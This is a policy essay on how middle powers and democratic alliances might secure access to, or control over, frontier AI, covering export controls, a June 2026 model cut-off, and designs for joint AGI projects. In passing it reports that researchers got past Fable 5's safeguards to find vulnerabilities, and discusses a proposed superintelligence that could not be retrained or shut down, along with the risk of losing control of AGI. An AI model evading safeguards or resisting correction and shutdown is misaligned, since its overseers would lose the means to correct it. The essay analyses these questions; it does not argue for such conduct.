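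The members plan working groups on innovation policy, the use of advanced AI, supply chains, secure industrial sites, and the security of technology. One of their aims is to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). They also want to depend less on any one supplier of critical minerals, with good reason, because China refines most of the world's rare earths. In 2025 the United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China, then lifted the restrictions within weeks as part of a deal to restore rare earth supplies.

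These plans have little funding so far. The US State Department said in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. Even the full amount would barely pay for one EUV machine. A second American project, worth up to $50 million, would check cargo records and verify shipments cryptographically, starting in Panama. This might eventually help customs officers catch smuggled chips, though most of the known smuggling routes run through South-East Asia.

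*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accuses Pax Silica's members of building "an exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain. The declaration doesn't name China, but it does mention economic coercion and unauthorised technology transfers, so the members probably do want to exclude China. Excluding China would make it harder for Pax Silica to also negotiate limits on AGI with the Chinese government.

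Britain has signed both declarations, but that gives it no obvious say over American chip exports. Its best-known contribution to the supply chain is Arm, whose customers have alternatives. Britain could still help the group by investigating companies registered in London that buy chips for hidden owners, or by sharing intelligence on smuggling. In return it might get more reliable access to chips, though neither declaration would let it stop an American developer from buying them.

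Leicht wants middle powers to bargain using the bottlenecks they control, and gives the Netherlands, home of ASML, and Taiwan, home of TSMC, as the obvious examples in the chip supply chain. Neither signed the San Francisco Declaration, the group's newest agreement.

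## What could democracies do without the United States?

The United Kingdom, the EU states, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia produce about 30% of the world's economic output, and some of them make parts that no American AI developer can easily replace. But they depend on the United States for most of their best AI models, most of their AI chips and much of their defence. A bloc of these countries could try to coerce the great powers into stopping AGI development, build a frontier developer of its own, or bargain for access and safeguards. Any of these could provoke American retaliation. In June 2026 Washington quickly cut off the allies' access to a model, even though it had no dispute with them.

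### Why Anthropic withdrew its models in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for defending computer systems. On 12 June, the US government issued an export control directive requiring Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

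Anthropic cut off Americans, though the directive did not require it, because the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had got round Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says that every other model it tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The company had an interest in playing down the problem, but it also trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time.

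American organisations got access back first. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Mythos 5 return to "certain trusted partners", as Fortune (2026) reported, and Anthropic restored it to a set of US organisations. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day. Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to new models, computing power for tests and a team to work on the government's priorities, but announced no such promises to allied governments.

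In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) calls the allies collateral damage of a domestic decision. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that Washington was trying to pressure an ally. This is not very reassuring, because an ally can't end a dispute by making concessions if Washington hasn't asked for any. The order made no exception for Britain's AISI, even though it had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

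The immediate harm was limited. The cut-off lasted 18 days, older models stayed available, and American customers lost access too. A future cut-off could be worse if the developer can check customers' nationality, because it could keep serving Americans. They would then have less reason to complain, and the restrictions on foreigners might last much longer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

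A month before the directive, Leicht's *Cut Off* predicted that access to frontier AI would become scarce and selective. So far this is true mainly of the models best at hacking. The first Mythos model went to 12 named partners, mostly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other organisations, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026). The leading companies have since released several stronger models to customers around the world.

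### What else Washington could withhold

Cutting off access to an AI model is probably the least painful thing Washington could do to an ally today, because customers can switch to an older model or a Chinese one. Cutting off cloud services would be far worse. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply roughly 70% of Europe's cloud computing, and an order to withdraw it could stop payrolls and hospital records as well as chatbots. Washington would hesitate to give that order, because the three companies might never win those customers back. Stopping chip sales would take longer to have an effect, because a country would keep the chips it already had.

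Washington could also respond to a dispute about AI in other areas, such as by imposing tariffs or giving less help with defence. In March 2025 it stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week to push the country towards negotiations. An AI agreement can't remove allies' dependence on the United States in these areas. Britain arms its nuclear submarines with missiles from a stock that it shares with the US Navy and that Americans maintain. South Korea faces a nuclear-armed neighbour and hosts about 28,500 American troops.

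The allies have leverage of their own over chips, but withholding new EUV machines would take years to have much effect. Withholding maintenance would hurt sooner, though it would also cut the supply of chips to everyone else. South Korea could probably do the most damage within months by withholding high-bandwidth memory, which Nvidia needs to make its best AI chips. But South Korea is also among the countries that most need American protection, and Leicht doubts that it, Japan or Britain would reliably join a project that Washington opposed.

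### Coercing the great powers

Conjecture, a London AI company, and ControlAI, the campaign group that drafted the British superintelligence bill, propose the most drastic plan, in which middle powers join together to stop anyone from building superintelligence. They argue that a middle power can neither win a race to superintelligence nor talk a superpower out of one. The alternative, which they call the "Vassal's Wager", is to back a superpower and hope that it wins, keeps control of its AI, avoids a war with its rivals and then respects its ally's sovereignty.

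Members would sign a binding agreement that took effect once they represented at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. They would accept inspections of their own AI research, stop exporting AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement, and restrict imports of AI services from them. If an outside country's research crossed an agreed line, all members would impose the same penalty at the same time, so that no member faced retaliation alone. The penalties would rise from tighter export controls to sanctions, embargoes and complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence, on the grounds that such dangerous research amounted to an armed attack.

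The plan depends on the coalition growing. Each new member would increase the disadvantages of staying outside, until one superpower could badly weaken the other by joining and leaving it to face the rest of the world alone.

Rich democracies alone could not start an embargo on the United States. The UK, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia easily pass the 20% threshold for economic output, but their roughly 760 million people make up only 9% of the world's population. Adding India would raise that share to about 27%, but India joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain group, in February 2026, so it is unlikely to join the embargo.

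Even a perfect embargo on new chips would not stop AI development. The earlier calculations assumed that the world's AI compute grows 2.6-fold a year and that better methods triple what each chip can do each year. On those assumptions, progress runs at a rate of ln(2.6) + ln(3). If compute stopped growing and methods kept improving at the same pace, the rate would fall to ln(3), a little over half as fast. This would delay AI development much longer than Britain could alone, but the coalition would need Taiwan and South Korea to enforce the embargo.

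Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, credits the Conjecture and ControlAI paper with honesty about what a ban would take. He thinks governments would never agree to it, because it provides no way to back out and greatly rewards any member that defects. Washington could offer one country data centres, chips or a trade deal to leave, which would make the remaining members weaker and more exposed. He adds that middle-power governments would resent being asked to sacrifice national interests for a global mission, and Americans would see the plan as an attempt to regulate their economy without their consent.

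A simple condition shows how strong this objection is. Let *V* be the value a member places on preventing superintelligence, and Δ the amount by which its departure would reduce the chance of success. Staying costs it *c* in American retaliation, and it gives up a reward *r* for leaving. If the coalition punishes defectors with a penalty *f*, the member stays when:

Δ × *V* + *f* > *c* + *r*

Suppose *V* is 100, *c* is 5, *r* is 3 and there is no penalty. The member stays only if its departure would cut the chance of success by more than eight percentage points. South Korea's departure might do that, but Australia's probably would not. A government that thought superintelligence would probably end its country's existence might set *V* at 1,000, and it would then stay if its departure would cut the chance of success by more than 0.8 points.

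Supporters of the plan likewise argue that a government would be hard to tempt into leaving if it expected superintelligence to destroy its state even if the Americans won. They also suggest heavy penalties for leaving. Both replies have some force, but such penalties also make governments more reluctant to join. The plan also requires governments to believe that superintelligence would destroy their states, and the British government evidently doesn't believe this yet, since it won't ban superintelligence at home.

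The coalition's threats would also have to be credible. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, warns that leaders may be unwilling to use force to uphold an agreement. It argues, however, that leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably be worried enough to follow through. This argument is good when applied to the United States or China, which would be giving up a great deal, but weaker for a country with no frontier developer, which would give up little by promising restraint.

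American retaliation is a bigger problem for this plan than for the other two, because the coalition's penalties would target the United States from the start. Members would also lose American AI whatever Washington did, because the agreement restricts imports of it. They would be imposing a cut-off like the one in June on themselves, with no end date. The paper acknowledges that timing is critical. A superpower that thought it was close to superintelligence might accept enormous temporary costs to finish building it.

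### Building a joint developer

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, published in November 2025 by Oxford University's AI governance initiative, proposes that countries form a partnership to build frontier AI models together. The 29 researchers and policy experts who wrote it, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, argue that countries without frontier AI must otherwise either depend on foreign models, which the supplier can restrict, or refuse to use them and be weaker as a result. The partnership would have a few large research centres and share data and computing. Members could contribute different amounts, as CERN's members do for the European physics laboratory, and receive licensing rights and access to match. Governments would oversee the partnership but leave its managers free to act quickly.

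The *Blueprint* is optimistic about staff. It reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This count is generous because it includes researchers who moved to California decades ago and don't intend to leave. Many of the most-cited researchers may also not know how to run a frontier training project in 2026.

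The plan for computing power looks too small. The EU intends to build five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. If each chip were worth two or three of Nvidia's older H100s, all five together would equal 1 million to 1.5 million H100s, still less than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The *Blueprint* projected that the hardware for a leading computing cluster would cost $20.6 billion in 2028. At the $38 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI estimates for a complete data centre, this would pay for about half a gigawatt, while OpenAI already had 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. The *Blueprint* says that matching American spending is neither feasible nor necessary, and points to DeepSeek and Mistral as companies that got fairly close to the frontier with much less. But getting fairly close may not be enough for a project meant to end dependence on those at the frontier.

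Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, estimates that a serious attempt would cost about $500 billion over four years.

| Item | Cost in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| About 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, and data centres for them | 275–300 |
| Rented and requisitioned computing until these are ready | 25 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Payments to limit political opposition, such as subsidies for electricity | 80 |
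| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
| Foreign AI agents to help with the early research | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

The items add up, though he calls them guesses and some look high. At the salaries he gives, his 150 senior researchers would cost at most $4.8 billion over four years, about half what he budgets for them. Computing is a far larger cost. He expects the data centres to need 5–6 gigawatts, which would cost about $190–230 billion at Epoch AI's rate. His figure is higher because it allows for the extra an inexperienced buyer would have to pay.

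Spread over four years, the project's $500 billion is $125 billion a year. That is less than a fifth of the $700 billion or more that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together expected to spend on capital projects in 2026, according to Brookings. But those companies serve billions of customers, which the project would not have to do at first, so Anthropic is a fairer comparison. It was spending nearly $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If that grows by half each year, Anthropic will spend about $325 billion over four years, roughly what Leicht sets aside for computing. If it doubles each year, the total will be $600 billion, and the project will fall behind. Leicht expected the project's price to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay, and almost six months have passed since he made that estimate.

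The bloc could afford the project, which would cost about 0.4% of its economic output a year. Britain's share by size of economy would be a little over £10 billion a year, more than twenty times the government's entire Sovereign AI fund. If only the EU, Canada and Australia took part, which Leicht thinks more likely, they would each pay about 0.5% of their output. He expects the project to have a frontier model about two years after it starts, if things go well.

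The harder part is getting chips. The *Blueprint* acknowledges in its notes that the project would in practice need American-designed chips for its computing power, and that its plans assume continued access to them. An administration that saw Fable 5 as too dangerous for foreigners might well refuse to let allies buy the chips to build their own version. The project would also need American AI agents to write its code in the early months, and Anthropic already restricts the use of its best models for developing rival ones.

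Leicht proposes a "coercion shield". If Washington blocked chip sales, coalition members would withhold lithography machines, raw materials and, if South Korea joined, memory. Nvidia would have a strong reason to lobby for the sales to continue. The threat could work while American officials expected the project to fail, because tolerating it would do less damage than a supply crisis. It would be less likely to work once the project began to succeed. The coalition he expects would also not include South Korea, so it could not withhold memory, the supply that makes the threat most immediate.

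Leicht also thinks that it won't happen, because treasuries would have to find $500 billion for a venture with no clear way to earn the money back. He still rejects a cheaper "fast-follower" project that stays a few months behind the frontier. If Washington withholds the best models, a follower can't study them, and if it doesn't, the allies can buy them. The *Blueprint* disagrees and argues that even a project that fell short would train researchers, attract others home and leave useful data centres behind. guywj, in *The Future’s Not Set*, praises Leicht's essay but worries that it could become a case for doing nothing.

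The disagreement depends partly on what the allies need a model for. A second-best model could keep a hospital's software running during a cut-off, but it might not stop an attacker who had the best one. The US government might also object to a second-best model. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Leicht pointed out that if allies released a free model four months behind the frontier, terrorists could use it, and American companies would have only four months to sell their own models before a free equivalent was available.

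### Control, or one more racer?

A joint developer would give its members a model that no foreign government could switch off, though the US government could still stop them from buying more chips. Such a developer would not necessarily make the world's AI development safer. *The Closing Window* argues that restraint becomes harder to coordinate as development spreads to more places, because there are more developers to satisfy.

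The race model from Armstrong and colleagues helps show when a newcomer does harm. In the earlier example with four teams, the leader was 0.15 ahead of the runner-up and the probability of disaster was 70%. If a new team joins well behind the others, nothing changes. If it joins only 0.05 behind the leader and dislikes losing as much as the rest do, the leader has to cut its precautions and the probability rises to 90%. If the newcomer hardly minds who wins, the probability stays at 70%. A project that failed would therefore not add to this risk. But its members would have spent $500 billion because they were not content for an American company to win, so a project that succeeded would be dangerous.

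The case for building a developer is stronger if the members are willing to give it up in negotiations. If they had a frontier model, they could offer to stop if the United States and China did, whereas today they have nothing similar to offer. The *Blueprint* expects members to gain negotiating weight even if they never take the lead. It also says a developer known for responsible work could attract scarce researchers and so push its rivals to be more careful. But Leicht would have members commit most of their money irrevocably, so that Washington could not easily buy them off. This would also make it harder to stop the project if it became dangerous, since each government would lose its investment.

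### Bargaining for access and safeguards

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht favours importing American AI on better terms, at least for now. He argues that middle powers are behind on money, energy, chips and talent, and that by the time they match last year's American data centres, American companies will have built much bigger ones. He also thinks a national project that fails slowly is especially harmful, because ministers can keep telling themselves that their own developer will solve the problem, and may force businesses to use its inferior models to keep it in business.

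He wants governments to negotiate long-term agreements with developers and cloud companies on behalf of their whole economies. To guard against price rises, a country should build its software so that it can switch between models. To guard against rationing when computing is scarce, it should buy from suppliers in several countries and keep some capacity at home, because it cannot stockpile AI as it can oil. For a complete cut-off, he suggests secure domestic data centres for military and intelligence work, and a weaker developer such as Mistral as a shared fallback. He does not think any country can eliminate the risk from a complete cut-off at a price it could afford in peacetime.

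In return, the allies can offer fast connections to the electricity grid. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that a one-year delay costs an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, and finds that speed matters more to companies than energy prices or tax breaks. A finished data centre also can't move, which gives the host country some leverage over its owner.

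But neither a contract nor a local data centre would have kept Fable 5 running in June, because the order applied to Anthropic, whatever it had promised its customers. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the letter ending the controls removed the licence requirement for "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of the models. Moving a copy from one company to another within Britain had therefore needed American permission too. The host government could seize the servers, but the company might delete the model first, and it would be very unlikely to send its next model there.

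A deal can give American companies a reason to resist such orders. If Anthropic had a fifth of its computing power in allied countries, a ban on allied customers would threaten the company's operations as well as its sales. This would have helped in June, when the US government seems to have given the allies little thought, but it would help less against a president determined to use AI as leverage.

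Forethought published a more ambitious version, which assumes that American companies will probably build superintelligence and that the United States could then dominate every other country. The allies' advantage is that Washington needs them to beat China. Under this proposal, they would host data centres, buy shares in the AI companies, use American AI so widely that cutting them off would be expensive, and support American foreign policy. In exchange, their businesses and armed forces would get the same access to AI as American ones.

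The plan's main argument against a joint developer is that catching up with the United States seems very hard. The rest of the plan suggests another reason. Allies are useful to Washington as suppliers of chips and data centres, but they would become rivals if they used them to compete with American companies. They couldn't use the same lithography machines as leverage both to protect a joint project and to get access to American models, at least not with the same administration.

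Forethought's plan relies on the allies threatening to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to buy Chinese AI instead, if Washington refused them access. The author admits that this is far outside what governments would consider today. Carrying out the threat would also undo the export controls that keep China behind, and leave the democracies dependent on a government they are not allied with. Leicht thinks the United States should nonetheless remain the partner of choice. The threat would only be useful if Washington believed it, and Washington could reasonably doubt that Japan or South Korea would arm its main rival in the region.

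At a later stage, the author would ask for kill switches that let the allies disable American data centres if Washington broke its promises. The final safeguard would be a superintelligence designed to refuse any order to attack or subjugate the allies. The United States would lose little from such refusals if it had no such intentions, but it would have to give up the ability to retrain the system, switch it off or replace it with an obedient one. That amounts to handing some military power permanently to a machine. The author acknowledges this difficulty, and also that the allies could hardly verify the safeguard, because they would need to know that no combination of people and other AI systems could overpower it.

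Using the same chokepoints to bargain for small concessions is much more realistic than using them to coerce the United States into abandoning superintelligence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year without Korean memory would cost American companies $300 billion, and Washington thinks there is a 10% chance that Seoul would really withhold it. The expected loss is $30 billion, so Washington would gain by granting any request that costs less. Guaranteed access for allied hospitals or a few weeks of safety testing would cost less than that. Abandoning superintelligence would cost far more, at least in the view of a government that thinks it is winning.

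### Which kinds of control could each strategy deliver?

| Strategy | Domestic halt | Worldwide halt | Steering | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coerce | Yes, in member countries | Only if both superpowers gave in, which is unlikely | Might slow developers if the chip embargo held | Members would lose most American AI |
| Build | Members could stop their own developer, after paying for it | No, though it would give them something to trade | Strong over the joint developer, weak over others | Yes, if it reached the frontier and kept getting chips |
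| Bargain | No effect, though new data centres would create interests opposed to a halt | No | Testing, incident reports and other cheap safeguards | Yes, while Washington allowed it |

Each country could legislate a domestic halt for itself, without any of the three strategies. Bargaining is the most promising way to get access, and the only one of the three that could start quickly without provoking the United States. It would produce some steering only if the allies asked for it. Leicht would rather they spent their influence on their own security and prosperity, and a minister who can get either cheaper AI or earlier safety tests may well choose the cheaper AI. One clause could serve both aims by requiring that any model an American company sells to allied customers, or runs in an allied data centre, go to AISI or a similar body at the same time as to American testers. It would have covered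 Mythos 5.1 only if Anthropic had sold the model to allied customers or run it in their data centres, and it would not cover a model that a company kept for itself in California.

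## What would an alliance that includes the United States have to agree?

An alliance that included the United States would have legal authority over the five developers that use the most compute and roughly three-quarters of the world's AI compute. It could halt or slow most frontier development if its members agreed to. But the most detailed proposals for such an alliance would have it build AGI before anyone else and rely on its lead to make the technology safer.

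### Winning first, setting terms later

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called this strategy an "entente". A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, scale up its AI quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. It would use the AI for military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to countries that backed it. As more countries accepted, its adversaries would become isolated, and eventually they would be better off giving up the competition and taking the same offer. Amodei hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies keeping the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

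The physicist Max Tegmark thinks such a lead would be worthless. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he argues that companies will probably build AGI before anyone knows how to control it. He also argues that if the democracies scale up quickly, China will too, and both will cut corners on safety. He calls this a "suicide race" because, unlike in an ordinary arms race, both sides lose if either one finishes.

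The disagreement depends on how likely people are to keep control of AGI, and on how bad it would be if an authoritarian state built one that it could control. Suppose that a controllable AGI built by democracies is worth 1, losing control is worth 0, and a controllable AGI built by an authoritarian state is worth *v*. If people keep control with probability *s*, and the democracies finish first with probability *w*, the expected value is:

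*s* × (*w* + (1 − *w*) × *v*)

To use invented numbers, suppose racing gives the democracies a 90% chance of finishing first but leaves the winner only a 50% chance of keeping control, while with a slower approach the chances are 60% and 70%. If authoritarian success is as bad as losing control (*v* = 0), racing is slightly better, at 0.45 against 0.42. If it is half as good as democratic success (*v* = 0.5), the slower approach is better, at 0.56 against 0.48. The two are equal when *v* is about 0.13. People who agree about the risks can therefore disagree about racing because they judge authoritarian success differently. If *s*, the chance that the winner keeps control, is close to zero however carefully anyone works, as Tegmark fears, finishing first gains almost nothing.

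A long lead over China won't make Anthropic or OpenAI more careful while they are racing each other. Supporters of an entente can argue that a lead gives the leader time to be careful, as it does in the race model from Armstrong and colleagues. But that model measures the leader's gap over its closest rival, and in late 2026 Anthropic's closest rival was OpenAI.

Tegmark would rather have every country set safety standards for AI out of self-interest, as countries already do for medicines and aircraft. Companies could sell any "tool AI" that people can control, but they would have to calculate the risk of AGI before developing it, as nuclear engineers do for a meltdown. Nobody knows how to calculate that risk, so for now the standard would amount to a ban on AGI. The standard would be hard to enforce, because general-purpose models are useful tools that become more like AGI with each release.

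Amodei has since moved some way towards Tegmark. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he still thinks that a pause is infeasible and undesirable, and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he now wants developers to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous stretch safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, which leaves that judgement to Anthropic.

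*How to win the artificial general intelligence race and not end humanity*, an Australian article published in The Strategist in late 2023, proposed that democracies both stay as far ahead as possible and pass laws that let regulators shut down exceptionally risky projects. Three years later, the democracies had the lead, but the United States still had no such law.

### Two designs for a joint project

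*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership whose closest model is the F-35, a fighter jet that the United States developed with Britain and other allies. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) models its proposal on Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a worldwide satellite network. The paper describes the proposal as work in progress and says that many of the specifics are certainly wrong, but they are precise enough to test.

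| | Belfield's partnership | Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" |
|---|---|---|
| Members | The US, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some European allies, with leading AI and chip companies | Founders: the US, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Others, including China, may join later |
| Votes | The US decides and consults the others | By shareholding, with 52% for the US; major decisions need wider support |
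| Ownership | Governments and companies invest together, and the companies can profit | The project owns the models and hires companies to build them |
| Site | The US | Half the computing in the US, half in other founding countries |
| Security | American agencies guard the sites and vet staff | Founders each hold part of the encrypted model and have kill switches for the data centres |
| Benefits | The US gets access first; members use the model online or through licensed copies | Investors share the profits; 10% of shares go to all countries in good standing |

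Belfield's partnership would order the next generation of AI chips, train one frontier model as a pilot and expand with each generation if the pilot went well. Eventually it would absorb the remaining private projects. Chipmakers would sell their newest chips first, or only, to the partnership, and private developers would get them once the partnership had moved on to the next generation. Belfield proposes this instead of a ban on private projects.

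Allies would pay for this without getting a vote. Belfield considers giving every member a veto, an equal vote, or a vote weighted by its contribution, but thinks each option risks deadlock or would let the allies outvote the United States. He expects the US government to make the decisions itself and to notify or consult the others. Allies could negotiate terms before joining, object afterwards, and leave if they were unhappy enough.

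Threatening to leave gives an ally the most leverage at the start, when the Netherlands or South Korea could delay the first data centre by withholding chipmaking equipment or memory chips. Once the partnership had trained AGI on American soil, an ally that left would leave the model behind. Britain has been in this position before. The Quebec Agreement gave it a veto over the use of the atomic bomb, but the veto lasted less than five years.

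Belfield ranks the partnership above private companies and a purely American project on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, resistance to misuse and avoiding a race. He ranks it second on security and last on feasibility. Several of the first-place rankings are hard to justify if the allies have no vote, because a president who only has to consult them can still rush the project or misuse the result. Consultation would help somewhat, since a reckless training run is harder to start in secret when several governments expect to see the risk assessment.

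Forethought's more ambitious project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, to get far enough ahead that it could slow down at dangerous moments. The author expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The allied founders would hold 15% of the shares and invest in proportion, so they would contribute about $150 billion to such a run. The author accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, and would "gladly trade" that for more control over its development, including the ability to stop and start. The trade is worth making only if the members can stop the project.

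### What would an ally's vote be worth?

The original Intelsat is evidence that the United States will sometimes share power over an important technology. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the Americans began with 60.1% of the votes, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed a further 12.5% from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. On budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days, which stopped the Europeans from blocking a decision permanently. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

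Intelsat was also set up quickly. Congress authorised a global system in August 1962, the founders signed their agreement two years later, and the satellites covered every continent by 1969. The United States could have built the network alone, but it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and it needed foreign governments to allow ground stations on their territory. It needs its allies more for AGI than it did for satellites, because they make essential parts of the chips. But AGI would have far greater military value, and even Intelsat struggled to get technical information that American arms-export rules covered.

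The Europeans accepted weak terms in 1964 partly because the agreement provided for a renegotiation, and from 1973 new terms capped the American vote at 40%. The same bargain would be much riskier with AGI. Forethought's draft treaty would replace its interim terms within five years after AGI is developed, or in 2045 if that came sooner. By then the most important decisions might already have been made, and the United States might no longer need anything from its allies.

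Under the interim voting rules, the United States would have 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, and other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

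The two-thirds of the votes would protect the allies less than it appears to, because companies' and individuals' shares carry no votes. If *n* is the percentage of shares that have no vote or that nobody has bought yet, and the total counts only voting shares, the American share of the vote is:

52 / (100 − *n*)

The US share of the votes reaches two-thirds when *n* is 22, so the United States could pass the test alone if companies bought nearly all of the 23% on offer. If the 10% for countries in good standing carried no votes either, companies would need to buy only 12%. At the start, when the founders might be the only voters, the United States would have 52 of the 67 votes, or 78%.

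The allies' main protection would be the founders' rule, under which a major decision needs the support of two-thirds of the nine founders, or six. The United States would therefore need five of its eight partners, and any four of them could block a decision. Britain could not block one alone. Forethought's summary of the plan includes this rule, but the voting clause of its draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes, so allied negotiators would have to make sure the treaty they signed included the rule.

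They would also have to check which decisions count as major. Forethought's list includes choosing the company that builds the model, limiting what values it can have, deploying it and releasing its parameters, but not starting a training run. The United States could therefore begin a run that every ally opposed, unless a safety policy, which would itself need a two-thirds majority, restricted training. In an introduction to its research on the subject, Forethought argues that allies can get most of the benefits of a joint project by influencing a few decisions, and that leaving the rest to the United States keeps the project feasible and less bureaucratic. This seems right for staffing and procurement, but the decision to train a more powerful model should count as major.

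Technology could make the votes harder to ignore. Forethought proposes encrypting the model's parameters so that nobody could read them unless six of the nine founders agreed. Cryptographers already have a way to split a key like this, which relies on the fact that it takes six points to determine a polynomial curve of degree five. Each government would hold one point on such a curve, and the key would be the height at which the curve crosses the vertical axis, so any six governments could recover it but five could not. However, the chips need the decrypted parameters to run the model, so whoever controls the data centre might copy them then. Similarly, the kill switches would work only as long as the host country couldn't disconnect them.

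Belfield describes a mechanism that would act earlier, by preventing chips from starting a frontier training run until every party had approved it cryptographically. This would give each party a veto over training as well as deployment. Engineers would have to build the mechanism into new generations of chips, and it would not affect the millions of chips already in use.

### What the members would have to agree

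An alliance could use the same powers to build AGI carefully or to stop anyone from building it. Either way, its governments would need legal power over what their own companies train and use internally, as well as what they sell. They would also have to ban rival projects within the alliance, because otherwise each company would have a reason to keep going in case another did.

Forethought's draft treaty would require approval for any training run above 10²⁷ calculations, and inspectors would check that the model couldn't do much to automate AI research. The limit would have to fall over time. If better methods made each calculation three times as effective every year, a run of 3.7 × 10²⁵ calculations could match today's 10²⁷ run after three years. Belfield's alternative, giving the joint project priority access to new chips, has a similar problem, because companies would keep the chips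 they had and get more out of them each year.

The members would need to agree in advance on what would make them stop. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how a project run by the US government could do this. Technical staff would report on a model at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing, and whenever it showed a capability on an agreed list. The threshold for reporting a capability would be well below the one for halting, to give managers time to react. Either staff or leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and a board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could block the project from training a new model. An alliance could adopt most of this, but it would need to put allied experts on the board.

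Inspectors would then have to check whether anyone was breaking the rules. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers too slowly may be busy with a secret training run. If a company secretly used 10,000 of its million chips, 300 random challenges would have about a 95% chance of reaching at least one of those chips. Allies could also let one another's inspectors into data centres, which rivals would find much harder to accept.

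Security against theft is just as important, because a thief doesn't have to follow the alliance's rules. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from RAND, an American research organisation. In 2024 no AI company met the third level, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees. Only the top two levels are meant to stop determined states. Reaching those levels would involve intrusive vetting, travel restrictions and windowless offices, and would probably drive some researchers away.

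With more members, the technology could be stolen from more places. One reader commenting on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thinks it is hard, if not impossible, to keep a multinational project from spreading the technology, and that this could outweigh the arguments for such a project. If each country had an independent 3% chance of a serious leak every year, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 3% for one country and 24% for nine. An alliance could reduce this risk by keeping the complete model in a few places, but the fewer places it used, the more the allies would depend on the countries hosting the model.

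Finally, someone has to restrain the government that holds the system. Current Affairs, a left-wing American magazine, attacks the entente for dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while handing enormous power to the US military and its president. Forethought shares some of this worry, and argues that a coalition is less likely than a single country to become authoritarian because each member fears the others and will insist on safeguards. Its draft treaty would also bar the AI from being loyal to any one country or person. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei warns that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that human soldiers might refuse, and says that courts and legislatures should oversee autonomous weapons.

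As of early December 2026, the alliance would have to create most of this from nothing. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have already passed binding state laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier developers, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

| Requirement | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
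| Power over its own companies | American state laws, the EU's power to withdraw models from its market, and US export controls | A US federal law that can halt training |
| A ban on rival projects | Nothing | A joint project or halt for the ban to protect |
| Shared thresholds for stopping | Each company's own safety framework | Thresholds that governments have agreed and can enforce |
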